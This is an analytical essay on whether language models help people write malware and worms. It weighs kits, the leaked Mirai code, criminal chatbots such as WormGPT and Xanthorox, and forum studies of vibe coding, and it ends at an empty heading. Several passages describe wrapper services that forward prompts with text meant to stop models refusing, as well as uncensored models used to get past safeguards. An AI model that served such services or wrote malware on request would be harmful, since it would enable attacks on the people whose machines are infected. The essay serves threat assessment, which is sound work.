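# Evidence on whether language models help people write malware and worms

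## What uplift means and what worm authors could do before language models

Malware is software written to harm, spy on or extort the people whose machines it runs on. A worm is malware that copies itself to new machines or accounts without a person directing each step. Programmers have written both for decades. In the 2020s, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became able to write computer code on request, and some people ask them for malicious code. Many reports from AI developers, security companies and academic researchers leave little doubt that this happens. The dispute is over whether the models let new people build malware, and worms in particular, or mostly save time for people who could already build it.

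A worm is distinct because it spreads itself, though newspapers often call it a virus. Lemos and Alijo (2001), in *"Anna" virus toolkit pulled from Net*, for instance, classed the "Anna Kournikova virus" as a worm because it mailed itself to other people. A victim may still have to click on something, but nobody has to choose the next victim or deliver the code.

### Uplift, entry and speed

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference between what a person achieves with an AI model and what the same person would achieve without it. If someone asks a chatbot for a worm and gets one, the transcript shows what they achieved with the model, but researchers can only guess whether the person would otherwise have given up, searched the web, downloaded somebody else's code or paid a programmer.

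Uplift can take two forms: an entry effect, which lets someone build malware they otherwise could not, and a speed effect, which lets someone who could already build it do so faster or produce more. The two are easy to confuse because either can produce the same increase in total malware.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people in the world can write a working worm and each finishes two a year, for a total of 200. If a language model triples their speed, they write 600 a year. If the model instead makes nobody faster but enables 200 more people to write two worms a year each, the total is also 600.

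Victims face 600 worms a year in either case, but the difference matters a great deal to the police. If the model has only made existing authors faster, the police still have 100 people to watch, deter or arrest, many of them with aliases and a past that investigators can trace, and jailing ten of them removes 60 worms a year. If it has brought in newcomers, there are 300 people, 200 of them previously unknown, and jailing ten removes 20. The two effects can also combine. For example, 150 authors who each write four worms a year would produce the same 600. A rise in the number of worms is therefore poor evidence for an entry effect unless we also know who wrote them.

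The two effects are harder to separate in practice than in the arithmetic. Most adults could probably learn to program in a few years, so "could not have built at all" has to mean something like "could not have built with the time, money and patience they would have spent". A person who would have needed two years of study but would have quit after a week therefore counts as an entrant. "Novice" here means a person without training in security or programming, but some studies define it differently.

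Enabling new people to write malware matters more for worms than for most other kinds, because a worm's damage is not limited by how much work the person who releases it can do. Someone who breaks into companies one at a time can reach only a few in a week, while a worm released by one person in February 2001 reached hundreds of thousands of computers.

### What a worm has to do

Much ordinary malware has an operator who chooses a target, watches what happens, and fixes the malware and tries again if something breaks. A worm has to spread from one machine to the next without an operator. It has to run properly on machines its author has never seen, with different hardware, software and settings. Many of its attempts will fail, so it also has to keep going after a failure without stalling or crashing the machine it is running on.

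The Mirai worm of 2016 did these things well. It spread among poorly secured household devices and turned them into a botnet, a network of infected machines that an operator commands together, which it used to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked the worm for seven months, estimating its size from the traffic that reached 4.7 million monitored internet addresses and collecting samples with decoy devices. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The paper attributes this partly to its author keeping its behaviour simple, so that it would run on many kinds of router, camera, printer and video recorder. Mirai could also tolerate losing devices. Restarting a device wiped the malware from its memory, but a vulnerable device could be reinfected within minutes, according to KrebsOnSecurity's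 *Source Code for IoT Botnet Mirai Released* (2016).

Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, describes how a later version of Mirai caused an outage at the German internet provider Deutsche Telekom in November 2016, affecting 900,000 of its routers. This version had a new way of infecting routers, but it was buggy and knocked them offline while trying to take control of them. Its author, a British man named Daniel Kaye, said at his trial that he had never meant the routers to stop working, since he wanted them for his botnet. Kaye was already known for selling hacking services and had started from a worm that worked, but he still failed to make his version run reliably on unfamiliar machines. Anyone who relies on a kit, leaked code or a language model has to solve the same problem.

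### The Anna Kournikova worm of 2001

Some people released worms without writing the code themselves. On 11 February 2001 Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old from the Dutch town of Sneek, released an e-mail worm he had made with a kit that anyone could download for free. The worm posed as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. Lambers (2001), in *Prosecution of Author of “Kournikova” Virus*, puts the number of infected computers in the hundreds of thousands, though the worm did little damage compared with the earlier "Love Bug" and "Melissa" outbreaks.

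*Malicious Code* (Smitshoek, 2001), a paper from three weeks after the outbreak, explains that the kit's user filled in a form, choosing a name and a payload among other things, and the program then built the worm. De Wit, alias OnTheFly, declared on his website that he knew nothing about programming. In InternetNews' *Why OnTheFly Will Land InTheClink*, a veteran of the Dutch hacking scene called him "less than a script kiddie" (a script kiddie runs other people's hacking tools) because he had only clicked five buttons. Smitshoek counted more than 100 such generators on the internet and concluded that the affair proved people could make viruses without being able to program.

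"Proved" is too strong, because Smitshoek had only de Wit's word for it, and de Wit was about to face the police and had reasons to look harmless. *Kournikova virus kiddie gets 150 hours community service* (Blincoe, 2001) reports that the court that sentenced him that September stated in its verdict that he "was not a layman in the field of computer viruses". It also reports that he worked in a computer shop and by his own account had collected about 7,200 viruses. InternetNews' *Creator of ‘Onthefly’ Worm Identified* (2001) adds that in the weeks before the outbreak he had posted the source code of another virus, under the same alias, to an online discussion group.

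None of this contradicts his claim that he could not program. But it does mean he was a hobbyist who knew where to find a kit and had some idea what it would do, which most people would not. The kit made up for the one thing he said he lacked, the ability to program. If he was telling the truth, this is a clear entry effect, two decades before chatbots could write code.

The kit's help was narrow, though, because a user could only pick from the options its author had thought of. Lemos and Alijo note that every worm from this kit carried the same date, 26 January, the birthday of the 18-year-old Argentinian who wrote the kit. De Wit's worm also faded quickly, in Smitshoek's account, partly because technicians had learned from the Love Bug how to filter such messages. The kit can build another worm of the same type, but if defenders block the whole type, a user who cannot program has no obvious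 next move except to wait for someone to write a better kit. A language model might add something here, since its user can ask for changes that no kit's author foresaw.

### The release of Mirai's source code in 2016

On 30 September 2016, Mirai's author, under the alias "Anna-senpai", posted its complete source code on Hackforums, an English-language hacking forum. KrebsOnSecurity doubted that the motive was generosity. Malware authors often publish their code when investigators come close, so that they won't be the only people with a copy if the police arrive with a warrant. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, prosecutors named the poster as Paras Jha and stated that other criminals had used variants of Mirai in attacks ever since. If KrebsOnSecurity is right about the motive, working worm code will reach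 the public from time to time whatever happens in AI. This happened again in 2026, when the code became public for a worm that spread through the online libraries from which programmers download ready-made code.

Other people began using Mirai's code within weeks of its release. SecurityWeek reported that the network company Level 3 saw infected devices more than double afterward, to nearly 500,000, spread over several new botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues gathered 1,028 samples of Mirai, sorted them into dozens of variants, and traced them to 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another.

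The 33 groups may not represent 33 new worm authors. Antonakakis and colleagues warn that they could not conclusively tie each group to a separate operator, and Bursztein, who worked on the same study, thinks there were fewer operators than groups because several groups attacked the same victims. So at least several people, and perhaps many, could run the released code, but Bursztein observes that very few of the variants grew large enough to take down a major website.

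Programming does not seem to have separated the few from the rest. One group of servers belonged to a variant that evolved fast and gained new features over its active life, but the group ranked only 19th of the 33 by traffic, which the researchers used as a rough guide to size. The group that ranked first ran a variant whose samples showed no development. It was the botnet behind the October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The attack cut many people off from Twitter, Netflix and PayPal. Whoever ran the botnet seems to have had little need to improve the code once it was in use. The traffic figures come from a single American internet provider, so the exact ranks are less reliable than the general pattern.

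Where court cases have named these operators, they have tended to have some skill or to have worked with someone who did. Antonakakis and colleagues write that Mirai demonstrated what "novice malicious techniques" could do to well-defended targets, but they are describing the techniques rather than the operators. One example is Kaye, who confessed that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors. Another is Kenneth Schuchman, a young American who with two partners rented out a series of botnets that began from Mirai's code. According to Sophos' *Satori IoT botnet author sentenced to 13 months in prison*, a partner known as Vamp did most of the programming, one known as Drake handled sales and customer support, and Schuchman looked for new vulnerabilities and helped with development. The release of Mirai's code gave Vamp and Kaye a head start, which is a speed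 effect. Drake's role shows that a person could make money from a worm without writing any of it if he had a partner who could.

A figure for a language model's uplift means little unless the reader knows what the comparison group had to work with and what their worm was supposed to do. In another invented case, 100 novices each get a weekend to produce a working worm. None succeeds from a blank page, 40 succeed with a kit or a leaked worm to start from, and 50 succeed with a language model. The model's uplift is 50 people compared with the blank page, but only 10 compared with what was already on the internet. If the worm must also work against current defences that stop everything the old kits produce, perhaps only two novices succeed with a kit while 45 still do with the model, and the uplift over the kit rises to 43.

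### What each kind of evidence can show

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether language models have an entry effect. The order here, from weakest to strongest, applies only to that question.

Sellers' claims come last. An advertisement for a criminal chatbot shows that somebody expects to find buyers, but the seller profits from exaggeration. People with nothing to sell can also inflate their numbers. Mirai's author, while giving the code away, claimed as many as 380,000 infected devices, at a time when Antonakakis and colleagues measured a steady population of 200,000 to 300,000. The gap is consistent with exaggeration, though the two counts may have used different methods.

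Posts on criminal forums are better evidence, because people there also ask for help and complain when a tool disappoints them, which gives some idea of what they can and cannot do. But the posts are a biased sample, because boasters and beginners post much more than competent people with something to hide.

Recovered malware, meaning samples that defenders have caught and taken apart, certainly exists, and an analyst can check whether it works. Analysts can learn much less about its author, because a finished program seldom reveals how skilled that person was or what help they had. Recovered samples also leave out any malware that defenders failed to catch. Using code and infrastructure, a very well-equipped team identified 33 groups of Mirai servers but could not establish a firm count of the operators.

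Companies publish threat reports describing misuse they found on their own services or in their customers' networks. These reports are better evidence than recovered malware of whether language models enable new people to write malware, because an AI developer can read a user's requests, which reveal a lot about what the user understands. The main bias is that each company sees only its own service or customers and chooses which cases to publish. An AI developer will miss anyone who uses an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves.

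Court records can link a piece of malware to a real person and give their work history, partners and sometimes a confession. The verdict against de Wit, for example, gives reason to doubt that he was as ignorant as he claimed. But court records are biased towards people who get caught, and de Wit was unusually easy to catch because he covered his tracks badly and then turned himself in. Lambers notes that his was the first Dutch prosecution for spreading a computer virus and that such cases were also rare in other countries.

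Only a controlled trial observes both halves of the definition of uplift. The organisers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results, as the research institute RAND has done with hacking tasks. Random assignment lets them estimate what people with a model would have managed on their own, which is hard to establish from any other kind of evidence. Trials are less realistic, however, because volunteers working on practice tasks stand in for criminals with their own motives, deadlines and contacts. Even a perfect trial would show only what people can do with a model, not how many of them would want to release a worm.

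## Chatbots sold to criminals as unrestricted

In 2023, sellers on criminal forums began advertising chatbots that would write malware without the refusals of ChatGPT and its competitors. The sellers' claims are weak evidence, but anyone with some cryptocurrency can try to buy the chatbots and check, as researchers have done repeatedly. Some of the products did not exist, and most of the others were ordinary models under other names.

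### WormGPT and FraudGPT in 2023

WormGPT was the first of these chatbots to become famous. Its seller, alias "Last", announced it on Hackforums in March 2023, according to Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality*. Last promised an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with anything illegal, including writing malware that almost no antivirus program would detect. In the best-known test of WormGPT, which did not involve worms, the security company SlashNext asked it for a fraudulent business e-mail and found the result persuasive.

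Krebs on Security (2023) traced the alias to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had already sold malware on the forum. Licences cost 500 to 5,000 euros, and Morais said that roughly 200 customers had paid. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an academic study of such services, counted 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used, worth $28,325 in total, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is well short of 200, although some customers may have paid earlier or by another route. Lin and colleagues also paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers reported the same on forums.

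Morais was more candid with a journalist than with his customers, saying that anyone who tested WormGPT would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI". He closed WormGPT on 8 August 2023 after heavy press coverage. SOCRadar reports that the next day another seller was advertising a replacement, Evil-GPT, for $10.

The security company LevelBlue reported that FraudGPT appeared in July 2023 at prices from $90 and that its seller boasted of thousands of sales. Lin and colleagues paid for it and received nothing. Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, negotiated with the seller over Telegram and eventually got a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for a program to break into FraudGPT's own login page. Talos concluded that there was no product, and several other victims reported the same experience.

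Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes FraudGPT as a staple of the underground economy and says buyers use it mainly to run scams and seldom to write complex malware. Both accounts could be right if other sellers later took over the name, as happened with WormGPT.

### Training a model and reselling one

Building a language model from scratch takes specialists, huge amounts of text and more computing power than any known criminal group can afford. It is much cheaper to train an open-weight model further on malware and hacking guides, which might teach it things an ordinary chatbot does not know. Morais claimed to have done this with GPT-J, a small open-weight model.

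A seller can also offer a chatbot without training a model. The seller sets up a website that forwards each customer's question to someone else's model, along with text meant to stop it from refusing, and returns the answer. Programmers call this kind of product a wrapper.

A model with extra training on malware could, in principle, make its users more capable than people who use ChatGPT. A wrapper gives users only what the underlying model can already do, without the refusals, and it stops working if the model's owner blocks its access.

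Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, found 14 services for sale and obtained nine. Six sent their customers' questions to OpenAI's models, one used an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and two consisted of ready-made prompts for an existing chatbot, so none appears to have run on a model that its seller had trained. The researchers had to infer three of the seven models from the style of the answers, using a classifier that was right about 87% of the time, but other evidence supported these identifications. In January 2024 OpenAI retired two of its older models, and three of the services stopped working.

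### WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT and Xanthorox

The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original product ended, but Rapid7 writes that the later versions share no code with it. CyberScoop reports in *Uncensored AI tool traced to Mistral, xAI, Grok* that researchers at Cato Networks traced two of these versions to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. One website using the WormGPT name claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors. Ciancaglini and Sancho are suspicious of that figure in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, their review of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro.

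A version sold as WormGPT 4 appeared around September 2025, advertised as "AI without boundaries". It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access, far less than Morais had charged. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 571 subscribers to the product's Telegram channel, which anyone could join without buying anything. The sellers would not say what model they used.

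KawaiiGPT, which Unit 42 first saw in July 2025, is free. Its maker claimed more than 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week. According to Ciancaglini and Sancho, it is a wrapper for the commercial models DeepSeek, Kimi-K2 and Google's Gemini, though its maker presented it as a custom-built model.

Xanthorox's creator advertised it openly from February 2025, with a website and instruction videos. It cost $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for an advanced package. The creator said that it ran custom-built models on private servers and did not depend on any outside company. The number of users is not public.

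*The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, reports that the chatbot repeatedly identified itself as Gemini Pro when asked what it was. Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models, a useful check because chatbots often give wrong answers about themselves. As far as the researchers could tell, the creator had used additional training only to remove refusals and to give the chatbot a flirtatious female persona. Xanthorox could not browse the internet and had no information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities.

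The pattern continued in 2026 with Kriminal, a service with plans of up to $99 a month. It described itself as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but the security company ThreatDown found that it runs no model of its own and resells answers from other companies' models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that Kriminal's code listed Grok as the main model and that the chatbot gave the same answer when asked. Kriminal's website claimed over 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of about eight messages per user.

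Prices have kept falling. MessiahGPT costs from $8 a month after 50 free questions, according to Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8*. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes the service based on research by the security company Trellix. Another subscription service, Luciferus, appeared on a hacking forum in September 2026. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found it could generate malware.

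Some sellers do use open-weight models. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes one, Nytheon AI, but its models were also ordinary ones. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure at the end of 2025. They think this is because AI companies have already spent billions of dollars on better models than a criminal could build.

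### What the code was worth

Lin and colleagues gave the nine services 31 requests taken from sellers' advertisements, most of them for malicious code, and repeated each request three times. They checked how often the code compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program and run it. The rate ranged from 5% for XXXGPT to 67% for EscapeGPT. Price did not predict the rate. Code from BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, compiled 22% of the time, compared with 57% for Evil-GPT, which cost a single payment of $10.

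Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. Two security professionals read 30 samples that had compiled and escaped detection by antivirus programs, and judged 26 of them to be malicious. The researchers also tested 50 attempts by the services to write attacks on two known flaws in a real program. Only 22 compiled, eight of those just printed a description of the flaw, and none succeeded. Seven of the generated attacks did work on a practice system with deliberately easy holes. These results come from GPT-3.5 and other models of its generation, so the failures are weak evidence about what a wrapper around a 2026 model would produce.

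The newer products did better. Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a script to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer, as ransomware does. Unit 42 called the resulting script functional in one place and rudimentary in another. KawaiiGPT produced simpler scripts, including one for stealing e-mails. Unit 42 judged that KawaiiGPT's code was not very novel but automated standard steps of an attack.

Sancho and colleagues rated Xanthorox's code more highly. They asked for two programs, one to run a hidden payload and one to disguise other code, and found both readable, well commented and effective enough to use directly or build on. However, their requests specified technical details that few beginners would know to include, so the test shows what Xanthorox can do for an expert, who would mostly gain speed. A novice would have more use for Agentex, an add-on that supposedly turns a plain list of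 what the user wants into a finished program, but Sancho and colleagues could not test it and saw only the seller's demonstration video.

None of these tests reportedly produced a worm. This is weak evidence that the products could not write one, because neither Unit 42 nor Sancho and colleagues describe asking for one. The closest result was a KawaiiGPT script for moving from one computer to another on the same network. The attacker must already have a valid login for the second computer, and Unit 42 does not describe the script as copying itself.

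A criminal who wanted a worm in 2023 could buy one instead of using a chatbot to write it. Lin and colleagues found a ready-made worm for sale on underground forums for $399. That was twice the monthly price of the most expensive chatbot in their study, but the buyer did not have to get any generated code to work.

### Models that criminals run themselves

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no supplier who might read their requests or close their account. Criminals like the idea, but those in the forum discussions in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) were often disappointed with the results. Participants put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted, plus 3 to 12 months of training. They said that without this investment the models "hallucinate a lot", meaning they produce errors stated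 as fact. One vendor of offensive hacking tools, who presumably had the skill to make a local model work, called local deployment "more of a burden than something productive" and still found commercial models useful.

The two models that Check Point Research names in these discussions both date from 2023, so at least some of the participants were judging the approach by old software. Much stronger open-weight models were available by late 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that forum users were already recommending models from leading Chinese developers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying in November that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models". Kurtz has a commercial interest in the threat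 because his company sells security products. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, is less likely to be alarmist, but he reconsidered his own position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a run of critical software flaws came to light in October.

Uncensored versions are also easy to find. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) counted 6,644 of them on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, with over 22 million downloads in the 30 days to 4 July 2026. ThreatDown relied on the publishers' labels and did not test whether the models would write malware. The total also includes downloads for any purpose, and many people want an uncensored model for fiction or sexual role-play.

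It is less clear whether criminals have moved to these models. According to THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026), Check Point's July 2026 report found that attackers increasingly choose mainstream AI services because they are more capable and easier to get than underground ones. SecurityBrief reports the same preference for mainstream services over self-hosted models. Some attackers use stolen accounts to access the mainstream services. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of chat logs that attackers had left on computers, contains a single counterexample. One attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task.

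The complaint about errors is therefore probably out of date for anyone who can run the strongest open-weight models. The complaint about cost is harder to dismiss because larger models still need more expensive hardware. A criminal can avoid buying the hardware by paying a hosting company to run the model, but would then depend on a supplier again. Free models can also contain malware aimed at the people who run them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports five such "uncensored" models, downloaded 2,428 times by late November.

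### A lower skill barrier or a rebranded market

Unit 42 writes of a "democratization of cybercrime", in which virtually anyone with an internet connection can do what once took expertise. Its evidence is that the chatbots return complete scripts on request. But Unit 42's own analysts made the requests, so the test involved no novices. The forum posts that University of Cambridge researchers have studied come closer to showing what beginners do with such tools. Unit 42 also says that a user would need only limited programming experience to extend KawaiiGPT's e-mail-stealing script, but a novice has less than that. It adds that once the ransom note and payment instructions are written, the user can "focus solely on breaching the target system", which would be the hard part for most beginners.

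Rapid7 agrees that AI lowers skill barriers and lets more people attempt some crimes, though most of its examples are routine tasks such as writing scam messages, translating and debugging. It calls most of the "GPT" labels "disposable marketing shells" and finds little evidence that KawaiiGPT offers more than a basic chatbot, except that it makes crime look easy to beginners. Trend Micro similarly suspected in 2023 that some of these chatbots might be wrappers whose real purpose was to cheat customers. Yet Ciancaglini and Sancho, who found no real criminal models in 2025, also write that the barrier to entry "has collapsed".

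These positions can be reconciled, because the hype is about the brands, while the skill barrier depends on the underlying models. If Xanthorox is Gemini with fewer refusals, its ability to turn a novice into a malware author depends on what Gemini can do. The $300 a month buys an absence of refusals and an unverifiable promise of privacy. That could matter to someone Gemini would turn away, but it adds no skill that Gemini lacks.

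Most of the evidence comes from companies that profit from alarm. Unit 42's article advertises an AI security assessment, and Sancho and colleagues recommend a Trend Micro filtering product. In August 2026, ThreatDown warned that organisations had about six months to prepare for the next generation of attacks and advised them to adopt round-the-clock monitoring, which it sells. This is a reason to discount the broad warnings more than the test results, and to give extra weight to results that don't help sell security products, such as the verdict that Xanthorox was "somewhat underwhelming".

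The logs that Cisco Talos collected are better evidence about novices than any of the product tests, though they mostly come from mainstream coding tools. Talos found that unskilled attackers could get malicious programs that worked but had few functions, and that they struggled to improve them. One, who seemed to understand little about programming, had a model write software for flooding targets with traffic and appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model seems to have helped this person get started, but it is unclear from the logs how far they would have got with Mirai's code, which does much the same job and had been free to download since 2016.

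## What people on cybercrime forums do with coding models

Chat logs like those Cisco Talos found are rare, but criminals and would-be criminals have posted on forums for decades. Hughes, Collier and Thomas used these posts in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (March 2026) to study whether language models had made cybercrime easier to take up. In August they extended the paper to cover the first half of 2026. The researchers work at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde and declare no competing interests, unlike the security companies behind most of the evidence on criminal chatbots.

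The title refers to two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese science-fiction series, one person uses a package of AI agents to do the work of a whole gang. (An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and works through a task in many steps.) In "vibercrime", models help more beginners get into cybercrime, but the business stays much the same. The word comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the model's code with little thought about its structure.

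### How the researchers chose what to read

The posts come from CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 of the resulting 97,895 threads.

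The researchers drew 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a program had sorted the collection into. The remaining 2,603 were all the threads that a small language model, run on the researchers' own computers, had labelled as about coding with AI. Two of the researchers read the threads and grouped what they found into themes. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

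One of the model's labels was for threads in which someone described how AI coding had helped them overcome a barrier, which is close to an entry effect. The model gave this label to 106 threads, about 0.1% of the total. But when the researchers read the threads, they found that the model had nearly always chosen the wrong label, although about 80% of the threads it had picked out did concern AI and coding. The figure of 106 is therefore useless as a count of newcomers. The model's selection also misrepresented the forums as a whole, because it missed more common uses of AI found in the other 600 threads.

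The study's conclusions about skill therefore depend on the judgement of two careful readers. Nobody counted how many beginners tried to write malware with a model, or how many succeeded.

### Coding with models up to the end of 2025

The people who found models useful for programming mostly had some skill already, and they used them for ordinary tasks. They asked a chatbot when they would previously have searched the web for an error message, copied code from a site such as Stack Overflow or checked a reference sheet. One forum member had spent an hour trying ten scripts to list the subject lines of his e-mails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Many of the success stories, like this one, came from hobbies or legal jobs. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model discovering a new vulnerability or meaningfully improving a payload, the part of a malicious program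 that does the damage.

Many members thought that a user needed to know some programming to benefit from a model. One wrote that otherwise "you won't know what part of the code broke". The researchers altered the wording of posts to protect the people who wrote them. When another member posted a tutorial on using a model to disguise malware, a reader replied that if this was the next generation of malware, threat analysts would have little work to do.

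Beginners benefited much less from the models. The researchers saw no significant evidence that criminal chatbots had helped beginners learn or build working tools. Beginners also found little use for coding assistants compared with the ready-made scripts that members sell or give away.

Hughes and colleagues found no market on these forums for AI services that spread infections or manage botnets, and almost no discussion of using agents to run such operations. Models had made more difference to businesses that already depended on volume, such as spam websites that earn advertising money, fake social media accounts and romance scams, though members still described a lot of editing by hand.

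### Why a ready-made script can beat a model

A ready-made script has usually worked for someone already. Earlier users have found some of its faults, and a beginner who gets stuck can ask people who know it. Hughes and colleagues describe how this help became a business. Sellers of tools that were hard to use began charging to set them up and later ran them for customers, who could then commit a crime without seeing any code.

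A beginner who asks a model for a program gets one that nobody has run. The beginner has to know what to ask for, notice when the program fails and describe the failure well enough for the model to fix it. All of this is harder for someone who cannot read the code.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a program has ten parts and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the faults are independent, all ten parts work in about 35% of attempts. A skilled user who finds and repairs nine out of ten faulty parts raises the success rate to 99% for each part and about 90% for the whole program. A beginner who cannot find the faults stays at 35% and would do better with any script that works more often.

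If a newer model gets each part right 99% of the time, the beginner's programs work about 90% of the time and the skilled user's about 99%. The advantage of skill shrinks from 55 percentage points to 9, even though the beginner has learned nothing. An agent that tests and repairs its own code would have a similar effect. Findings from 2023 to 2025 describe beginners using the models of those years, so they may not apply to newer models. The arithmetic leaves out the problem of knowing what to ask for, which a more reliable model would not necessarily solve.

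Ready-made scripts also become less effective over time, and according to Hughes and colleagues, their makers tend to give them away when that happens. As with the Kournikova kit, a model's possible advantage is that it can change the old tool. The tutorial that forum members mocked was an attempt to do this.

### The spread of vibe coding in 2026

For the August revision, the researchers extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. They found that forum members had begun using Claude widely for coding in January, about when the legitimate software industry did. Most used it for the generic parts of an illegal business rather than for malware. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and many more people than before complained that their AI-written projects had become hard to maintain. Hughes and colleagues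 concluded that vibe coding had spread widely but that only people who were already skilled used it effectively.

The new sample is poor evidence of how common vibe coding had become, because the labelling model picked out 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers themselves had warned that its selections were misleading when used alone. A separate keyword count does support the researchers on this point, since the number of threads mentioning Claude rose rapidly in early 2026. The sampling problem affects the conclusion about skill less, because that conclusion concerns only the people who were coding with models.

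Whether forum members use coding models effectively depends on what "effectively" means. Hughes and colleagues report that many members announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. A study of the cybercrime economy would count this as a failure, but someone who can't sell a working program has still written one, and a worm can spread without anyone buying it. Hughes and colleagues don't report how many of these people could have written their programs without a model.

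### The people who do not post

Check Point Research saw much the same behaviour on forums in January and February 2026. Most users asked a model for malware as if typing into a search engine. More disciplined users write a detailed specification, then have an agent build and test the program in stages. Check Point Research warns that people who combine this method with expertise leave far fewer traces on open forums. Its main example is the developer of VoidLink, an advanced malware framework, whose use of AI was discovered only because of a security mistake.

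Forum studies may overrepresent unskilled people and underrepresent capable ones. Hughes and colleagues accept part of this objection. The forums they studied are open to anyone, so their data exclude invitation-only groups and people who communicate only in private. They also acknowledge that the most effective users may have little reason to post.

They reply that useful discoveries tend to leak. If some criminals had found a way to get much more out of models, others should by now be selling tools, services and guides based on it, since anyone who could demonstrate results would gain status and customers. The argument is good because the forums did fill with practical discussion of AI in areas where it changed a business, such as spam websites, which shows that researchers can detect a change by studying the forums.

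But the lack of a market for criminal versions of AI tools could mean either that the tools don't work or that a normal subscription is good enough. In one of the paper's examples, when members asked for simple AI bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use ordinary AI companies' agents, and no market developed on the forums.

There is also some direct evidence of activity that forum users mostly didn't discuss. Check Point Research reports that in March and April 2026 several criminal operations used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in campaigns lasting weeks. Hughes and colleagues found little forum discussion of agents in the same half-year, and most of it was about dull administrative work and running bots.

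The bias weakens conclusions about whether models make experts faster more than conclusions about whether they help beginners start writing malware. Experts could become several times faster without telling anyone. Beginners are common on open forums and like to boast, so if models were turning large numbers of them into malware authors, the researchers would probably have noticed.

Hughes and colleagues could more easily have missed beginners who never joined a forum because a model answered all their questions. They think this is unlikely to be common, since newcomers want other hackers' company as much as their knowledge, but their evidence for this comes from people who had joined.

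The researchers could also have missed rare successes. Suppose that none of the 600 threads chosen without the labelling model described a beginner who had built working malware. If those threads are treated as a simple random sample, then by a standard rule of thumb up to about one thread in 200 could still describe such a case, or nearly 500 in the full collection. That many cases would hardly change the economics of cybercrime, but a single malware author can start an outbreak.

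### Forums that vet their members

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) partly test the objection in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, because their data include forums that admit people only by invitation or after strict vetting. They studied 163 threads by 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, from January to July 2025. Nearly half of the threads came from XSS and Exploit, which they class as elite forums. They judged that 32% of the conversations showed high technical expertise and 40% showed low expertise.

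Results were not much different among more expert forum users. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", and that its users saw more promise in fraud than in writing malware. But their data end before vibe coding spread in 2026, so they provide little evidence about whether experts have since moved ahead of less skilled users in their use of AI.

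Experts have reasons to play down what beginners can do. A member of the forum Dread wrote that AI had given beginners a false impression of their abilities and that good malware still required advanced knowledge, but then admitted, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". Other members had reasons to exaggerate, including one who claimed to have written several remote-access and cryptocurrency-stealing programs with the Chinese model DeepSeek. Dupont and colleagues add that some contributors may be undercover security analysts, and criminals may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves even on a vetted forum.

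### Later studies from 2026

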